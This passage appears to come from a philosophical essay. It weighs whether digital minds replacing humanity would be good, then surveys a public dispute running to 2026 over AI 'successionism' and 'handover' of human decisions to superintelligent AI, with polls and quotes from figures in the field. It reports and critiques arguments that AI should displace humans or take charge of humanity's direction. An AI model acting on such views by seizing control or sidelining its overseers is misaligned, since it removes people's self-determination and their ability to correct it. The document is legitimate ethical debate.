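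Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test deals with the drawbacks of change. They imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and that people use gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

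A similar story tests how far Tomas's objection extends. A disease halves the birth rate, and people create digital minds to keep the hospitals and orchestras going. The disease then disappears. If Tomas wouldn't stop people from creating more digital minds, he has a reason to welcome some even without a disease. But this supports only a future that humans share with digital minds. The test requires that people could later reverse the change, and after human extinction there may be nobody left to do so.

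Ruth passes easily, since her principle has no attachment to the present. So would someone who wanted to change everything for no reason.

### Changing one thing at a time

Philosophers have long studied the trolley cases by changing one detail at a time. Some suggested that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means to save the five. Critics tested this by imagining a side track that loops back towards the five, with the stranger lying on it, so that the trolley will reach them unless his body stops it. Throwing the switch now uses him as a means too, but Singer reports that most people still approve. The suggestion therefore doesn't explain their judgements.

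Tomas can do the same with successors. He begins with kind, happy digital minds that grew up without any contact with humans, and he objects to them replacing humans. Then he supposes that they learned human languages, which makes little difference to him. Next he supposes that human couples raised them as sons and daughters, and that they still visit their parents' graves. If he now hardly objects, he mostly cared about family and history, and he should say so instead of talking about species. If he objects as strongly as before, he may care about biological humanity after all, and he has to defend that.

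The order of the changes can affect the answer. Lenman retells a scene from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* in which Sir Humphrey, a senior civil servant, gets a colleague to support compulsory military service by first asking him about teenage crime and discipline. Sir Humphrey then gets him to oppose it by asking about war and teaching young people to kill. Lenman says the colleague has discovered that his opinion wasn't stable. So Tomas should also start with a human child and make her less human one step at a time. If he draws the line in a different place this time, he doesn't yet have a considered judgement about where it belongs.

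For Ruth, we can keep total welfare the same and change who has it. Her successor future has 1,000 billion minds at level 10, for a total of 10,000 billion. In another version, 999 billion minds live at level 11 and the remaining billion live in agony at −989. The total is the same:

999 × 11 − 1 × 989 = 10,000

Under her principle, Ruth should be indifferent between them. If she would rather nobody lived in agony, she cares about how welfare is distributed as well as how much there is. She can give extra weight to the worst off without caring which species they belong to, but she can no longer judge outcomes by total welfare alone.

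### Changing places

One way to test a rule is to imagine being on the side it disfavors, as with Nozick's visitors, who would sacrifice us because their capacities are higher. Tomas can also imagine being a digital mind whose people have lived on a planet for a million years when happier humans arrive and politely suggest that the digital minds stop reproducing. If he would say no, he can't consistently expect digital minds to agree that humans matter more from every point of view. He can still appeal to loyalty to one's own kind, as Williams does, and digital minds can do the same.

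Ruth can imagine being one of the happy successors when somebody designs a mind that is happier still. By her principle, the successors should make way, and the same thing could happen every few years. She can object if the constant interruptions would make everyone less happy. Otherwise, she has to accept a future in which no people, language or friendship lasts once something happier is available.

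### Naming a price

*Moral judgment as information processing* reports that people who see an issue in moral terms tend to treat trade-offs about it as impermissible or taboo. But refusing to make a trade-off also has implications. If Tomas says that nothing could outweigh human survival, he must reject even a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk of human extinction when accepting it would save a billion other minds from torture, which hardly anyone believes is right.

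Tomas could instead go back to a fixed bonus for human survival. The successor future has 4,920 billion more welfare than the shared future, so he will prefer the shared future only if the bonus is larger than that. If he values risks in proportion to their probability, each extra percentage point of safety for humanity must be worth more than 49.2 billion, the welfare of about six billion people living at level 8. He may decide that this is too much, in which case he should prefer the successors. Or he may accept it, knowing how much he is asking other minds to give up.

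Ruth must favour letting humanity end even if successors would have a total of 5,081 billion, only 1 billion more than the shared future. If she hesitates even when she is certain of the figures, she probably gives some weight to humanity as well as to welfare.

### Which facts would change your mind?

Bostrom and Ord point out that when we judge a large change, we are uncertain about both what will happen and whether it would be good. To separate these uncertainties, each person can list the discoveries that would change their ranking. Learning that the successors were conscious and kind wouldn't change Tomas's ranking, but learning that they felt nothing would change Ruth's.

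Because she depends on that fact, her principle also tells her how to gamble on it. Let *c* be the chance that digital minds are conscious, and suppose that if they aren't, their lives are worth nothing. The shared future has 10 billion humans at level 8, who are certainly conscious, and 500 billion digital minds at level 10. In billions, the expected totals are:

Successor future: 10,000 × *c*

Shared future: 80 + 5,000 × *c*

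The successor future has higher expected welfare whenever *c* is above 1.6 percent. So if Ruth is only 2 percent sure that digital minds are conscious, she should prefer to hand everything over to them, even though this carries a 98 percent chance of a future with no conscious minds. She could avoid this conclusion by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but then she would no longer just be maximising expected welfare.

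### When you aren't sure which values are right

Ruth might end up 70 percent confident that only welfare matters, and 30 percent confident that human survival matters too. One simple approach is to act on the theory she finds most likely, but the result can depend on how she counts theories. Someone else might be 40 percent confident in total welfare, 30 percent in Cohen's case for keeping valuable things and 30 percent in Frick's case for sustaining humanity. They would act on total welfare, even though they are 60 percent confident that the end of humanity would be a loss in itself.

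Ruth could instead weigh each theory by how likely she thinks it is, as she would weigh possible outcomes. Suppose that on the second theory, human survival is worth an extra 10,000 billion. The table gives the value of each choice in billions. In the last row, Ruth chooses the shared future for now, finds out which theory is correct, and then decides whether humanity should continue. Waiting loses 100 billion in value.

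| Choice | If only welfare matters (70%) | If survival matters too (30%) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor future now | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shared future for good | 5,080 | 15,080 | 8,080 |
| Shared future, then decide | 9,900 | 14,980 | 11,424 |

If she had to make a permanent choice now, the successor future would be the better option unless survival were worth more than 16,400 billion on the second theory. But waiting is better than either permanent choice, because humans can still agree later to have no more children, whereas extinction may be impossible to undo.

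The calculation assumes a common scale for welfare and the value of humanity, and nobody knows how to find one. If Ruth chose a large enough figure, a theory she thought had a 1 percent chance of being true could outweigh everything else. As with delaying AI, waiting helps only if she learns something. The shared future closes off some options too, because people who have created billions of digital minds can't return to an all-human world without killing those minds or letting them die out.

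### Asking a wiser humanity

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would build a detailed model of each person's mind, then improve the model, without changing the person, to work out how their wishes would change with more knowledge and time to think. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

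This resembles reflective equilibrium carried out for everyone at once by a far better thinker. It might not settle the dispute between Ruth and Tomas. Nebel argues that full information often wouldn't remove a preference for the status quo, and the same may be true of a preference for humans. If the improved Ruth and the improved Tomas still disagreed, they would have no shared wish for the AI to act on.

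In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret objects that the proposal consults only humans who are alive now. He compares this with consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Perhaps men would treat women fairly if they thought for long enough, but nobody would want women's interests to depend on that. Moret thinks consulting only humans is even riskier for animals and digital minds, because people already make vast numbers of animals suffer for the sake of taste. He proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals such as squirrels.

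According to Moret, Yudkowsky replies that if humans ought to care about other minds, wiser humans would do so. He adds that including animals directly might lead to results we wouldn't like, and would be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret answers that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, although they have no power to insist on being included, and that animals are powerless in the same way.

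He also has doubts about his own proposal. An AI that cared about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. Pressing for the proposal might also provoke a backlash that left nonhumans worse off. So he claims only that we would have strong reasons to choose it if we could be sure of carrying it out properly.

Moret is right that somebody must decide whose wishes count before the AI can extrapolate anything. Humans might vote for Ruth's successor future after long thought, but if only humans voted, they alone would decide whether humanity should continue. Moret's electorate isn't neutral between Ruth and Tomas either, because it gives larger groups more power. He wants existing beings to decide which new ones to create, partly so that the AI can't fill the electorate with minds that are easy to please. But new minds would count as soon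 as they existed, and digital minds could soon outnumber everyone else, so people who wanted humanity to last would have to consider this before creating them.

### What consistency leaves open

The man described earlier, who hopes that everyone on Earth a thousand years from now will be white, could pass every test of consistency. He could have no false beliefs about race and say he would accept the same hope from a black man about black people. He could also draw his line in the same place whichever end of the range he starts from, and say exactly how much welfare he would give up for his hope. Most of us would still be more confident that he is wrong than that any of these tests is reliable.

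A test also can't determine which of two conflicting beliefs someone should abandon. Singer gives up the judgement that we shouldn't push the stranger because it conflicts with his principle, while others give up the principle. Ruth could likewise accept the 98 percent chance of an empty future and keep maximising expected welfare. Tomas can call this reckless, but he can't show that she has contradicted herself if she knows what she is risking and still thinks it worthwhile.

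## The public dispute over AI as humanity's successor, 2015 to December 2026

Ruth and Tomas are imaginary, but some people who build and fund AI disagree in much the same way. They seldom explain their values as carefully, so we often have to infer what values would make sense of their remarks.

### From Larry Page to the worthy successor

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism, Ryder's term. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. If digital minds can suffer, Singer's principle gives their suffering equal weight, but it doesn't follow that we should let them take over. Page needed another premise for that, perhaps that the future should belong to the most capable minds, or to those who would benefit most from it.

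Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. But inevitability doesn't make something good. Everyone will die, and doctors still try to delay death. If Sutton's forecast is correct, resistance may be a waste of effort. That is a reason to be resigned to the succession, but to welcome it, he must also value what comes after us.

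In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future." He proposed making it a crime to build AI systems that could overpower us and were designed to have their own self-interest. Ruth could agree with him, because one can object to risking everybody's lives without thinking that humans are irreplaceable.

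Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement, begun in 2022, to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it doesn't matter to him whether intelligence is biological or runs on chips.

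Verdon seems to assume that whatever the universe tends towards is good. But the universe also tends towards burnt-out stars, and nobody wants to speed that up. If he says that intelligence is different because it is valuable, then his argument depends on that value, and the direction of the universe adds nothing to it. Intelligence may not be what he values most. Someone who had followed his arguments online thought Verdon expected AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience.

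Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more explicit about valuing consciousness. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine.

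Cohen would object that this treats people as mere carriers of something valuable, as if Michelangelo's *David* were only a container for beauty. The torch comparison also doesn't support replacement, since one torch can light another without going out. To argue for replacement, Faggella needs something like Shiller's premise that resources spent on humans can't be spent on better-off minds.

David Shapiro used to hold a similar view. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he summarises Faggella as saying that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro no longer agrees, but he still finds the arguments compelling, because humans are organic machines and there is no scientific reason why we must always be superior to other machines. That is a good reason to expect more capable machines but not to give them our place, just as the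 higher capacities of Nozick's visitors didn't obviously entitle them to sacrifice us.

Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because human text had trained the AIs and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. He apparently cares more about our culture than about people. He probably also wants somebody to be there to read human text, since a library on an empty planet could preserve a lot of it without any AIs.

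Samuel's answer is close to Bernard Williams's. She writes that value is always value to someone, never to the cosmos, and that "we're valuable to us". She doesn't think this justifies keeping humans exactly as they are, because people have always changed. Farming, for example, reshaped our jaws. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes to welcome. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI should just be a tool for human flourishing. That is sensible if AIs feel nothing, but if they are conscious, he would have to explain why we may treat them as tools.

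### Panickssery and her readers

In a 2025 essay against successionism, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says biology hardwired into her. She makes no claim about what the universe should contain, and she thinks successionists miss the point when they ask her, as they often do, why value should require "biological meat-humans". She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same way about humanity. If extinction were nearly certain, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she objects to people who would choose one when humanity could have survived.

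She would accept humans improving very gradually if each generation grew out of the one before, people endorsed the changes, and nobody replaced anybody at any particular moment. She compares this to our evolution from chimps. She contrasts it with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

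Panickssery thinks a faster route might also be acceptable. A computer could accurately simulate her family and their descendants at enormous speed, and the latest generation could then come out to repopulate the world. Everyone in between would have to have really lived, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She might even agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant if she could reflect on and endorse each step. She seems to care much more about descent and consent than about any particular genome.

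One reader replied that biology had also hardwired a desire to hurt opponents, which the reader worked hard to suppress. Someone answered that this desire sabotages our other goals, whereas we can prefer humans without sacrificing anything else. The first reader disagreed, because a world that made no room for sentient AIs might contain less joy and fewer kinds of thought. The reader added that people can have an innate drive without endorsing it. That seems correct, so Panickssery's appeal to biology can't be enough to justify preferring humans. Her comparison with families supports her view better, since most people who reflect on their love for their families are glad of it.

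Another reader asked what "my kind" meant. If Panickssery is happy for her grandchildren to replace her, the reader said, she is already a sort of successionist, and "we're merely talking price". The reader also asked what would follow if the grandchildren adopted a sociable alien. A defender of Panickssery mocked the request for a definition by asking whether people who like good things must first define "good". A vague category can have clear members, but the defender then described "my kind" as including friends, loved ones and people who love a certain sort of enlightenment morality, and a machine might be any of these.

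Panickssery's gradual route, like Mogensen's proposal about ratifiable changes, raises the question of who has to endorse the changes. One reader changed so much between 2010 and 2025 that the younger self would have been horrified, and had resisted the changes for months. The older self fully approves of them, so the answer depends on which self Panickssery would ask.

Panickssery's replies to readers show how little she claims. When one reader argued that an AI with the right values would replace us only if that were the right thing to do, she said she had no reason to think her wish for descendants was related to the right thing to do. Another reader thought she was assuming that moral facts exist, and told her that her own judgement was enough. She broadly agreed and admitted her moral language had been sloppy. She still expects other people to want our species to exist and the right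 to prefer their own families, and she hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end.

This is a good basis for an alliance, but it gives Ruth no reason to join. The allies might also change their minds. One reader suggested that most humans, after reflection, might come to see having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child could have had a much better life. Panickssery could resist them, but by her own account she couldn't appeal to a neutral standard to show her preference was better than theirs.

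A different reader proposed dividing up the universe. People who want their families to flourish in biological bodies would get everything within a billion light years, and people who want as much value as possible, whoever has it, would get the rest. Tomas might accept, since he has never asked for every galaxy. But another reader pointed out that people with ordinary hopes don't want to risk everything they care about for someone else's small chance of utopia. Distance also doesn't resolve every disagreement. One critic of such schemes observed that filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for factory farms in another.

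### AI that displaces us and humans who become something else

Panickssery could accept very strange descendants, but not machines that took over. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, finds a similar division in Silicon Valley. AI successionists want to build autonomous superintelligences that displace us, like an invasive species on an island. Many others want "posthumans" who are transformed versions of ourselves, perhaps merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Torres thinks many in this second group also favour the extinction of our biological species, though they strongly object to AI successionism.

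The difference matters to anyone who values descent or a shared history. Ruth would be indifferent between the two kinds of successor if both would live equally well. Someone who cares only about human bodies would reject both.

Torres recognises that people can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us, and calls this the coexistence view. Torres considers it implausible, predicting that ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use resources that posthumans wanted. Even if this prediction is correct, people who hold the view may sincerely want a shared future and be mistaken about how to get one. The prediction also assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. If they shared Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things, they would have a reason to spare us even if we were useless.

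On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then does little else. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that superintelligence should replace humans, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying.

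If humanity succeeds by launching something else, that success gives it only instrumental value. Musk didn't say that humans should die out, but his remark gives no reason to keep them around afterwards. This is very different from the position he took in his quarrel with Page. It is also less reassuring than his hope in 2023 that a superintelligence would find us interesting, which at least gave it a reason to keep us.

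*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans "an intermediary step" and says that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Evolution doesn't have goals, so we can't literally have evolved to do this. Even if someone had designed us for it, we could still care about other things.

### Humans alive, but AI in charge

Ruxandra Teslo's essay is mainly about people who want humanity to survive. She distinguishes succession, in which humans are gone, from "handover", in which they live on as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose future an AI directs. Someone who was building AI at a large company told her that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

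Almost anyone could agree with that ranking. Scott Alexander, who in 2024 had asked what would make successors acceptable, makes a more positive case for handover. Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) lists five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

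This makes sense if what happens matters more than who decides. If the AI would choose more wisely and kindly than we would, somebody might suffer for our mistake each time we overruled it. It would be hard to tell that person that our independence was worth it.

Teslo doubts that we could ever be sure the AI was benevolent. Alexander's example assumes that we could, so this doubt doesn't address it. But she also asks questions that would remain even if the AI were perfectly kind: what democracy would mean in such a world, when most of humanity would have consented to it, and how people would still be useful to each other. Robert Sparrow would add that people with a kind master still aren't free, though Alexander could reply, as Morgan Luck does, that some freedom is worth giving up.

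Handover also leaves open whether humanity will continue. An AI that could arrange the world as it saw fit might come to agree with Ruth and gently persuade everyone to stop having children. Calling the AI fully aligned doesn't resolve this, because Ruth and Tomas would want it aligned with different values. If Tomas wants humanity to last, he should settle the question before he hands anything over.

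Alexander also worries that a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", as he puts it in an open letter that Torres quotes. But humanity would also be in a kind of childhood if it left every important decision to a godlike guardian.

Some people who dislike handover don't see how to avoid it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative except not building superintelligent AI is either worse or too unstable to last. If that is correct, anyone who puts human self-determination first has a strong reason to oppose building even a benevolent superintelligence.

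On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humans should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions, and that leaders of rival companies increasingly objected to this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to make society safer or more efficient. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already called a gradual handover to AI a "terrible idea".

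Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. His argument directly opposes the view that only results matter, but it doesn't favor humans. It applies to anyone who can take part in self-government, so it would also count against humans ruling digital minds without their consent in a shared future. It also doesn't guarantee that humanity will last, since people could legitimately vote for Shiller's peaceful extinction.

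He also distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. As the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (2026), he added that people might want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding and control of what matters. The distinction is less clear when AI does nearly everything than when it drives one car. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might still hold elections then, but they would hardly know what they were voting on.

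Some critics doubted Amodei's denial. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, mentions an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mowshowitz doubts the slide had full corporate approval and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Lovely's better argument is that nobody voted to replace human workers with machines. If legitimacy matters as much as Amodei says, it should apply to the decision to build such AI as well as to what the AI may do afterwards.

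### What the public and AI workers want

In an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 US adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

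The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more specific questions about the futures that AI companies describe as success. It surveyed just over 2,000 people, chosen to be representative of American adults. Teslo (2026) summarises the answers in *Building an unpopular world* as follows.

| Answer, in Teslo's summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make every major decision | 68% |
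| Have a negative view of a future run by AI | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These answers are mostly about handover. Ruth could want humans to make all the major decisions as long as humans exist, and still hope that they will decide to make way for happier minds. The 72 percent who oppose legal rights for AI may think that AIs feel nothing, or that an AI's feelings wouldn't matter. Singer's charge of speciesism could apply only to those who think the feelings wouldn't matter.

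Torres says that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose digital posthumans taking over. The poll doesn't support so strong a claim, because it covers one country and 41 percent of the sample didn't reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, though some of them may have been unsure.

There are only informal estimates of support among people who work on AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with even more support inside AI companies. Teslo based this on her impressions, not a survey, and had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. She thought succession was much less popular than handover. Samuel wrote that succession was "not a fringe view", but she was reporting on a symposium for people interested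 in it. Panickssery believed that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI, but one of her readers simply said this wasn't true.

Even an accurate count of the supporters of handover wouldn't show what they value. The man who told Teslo he could see no other option might count as a supporter, though he would have preferred something else.
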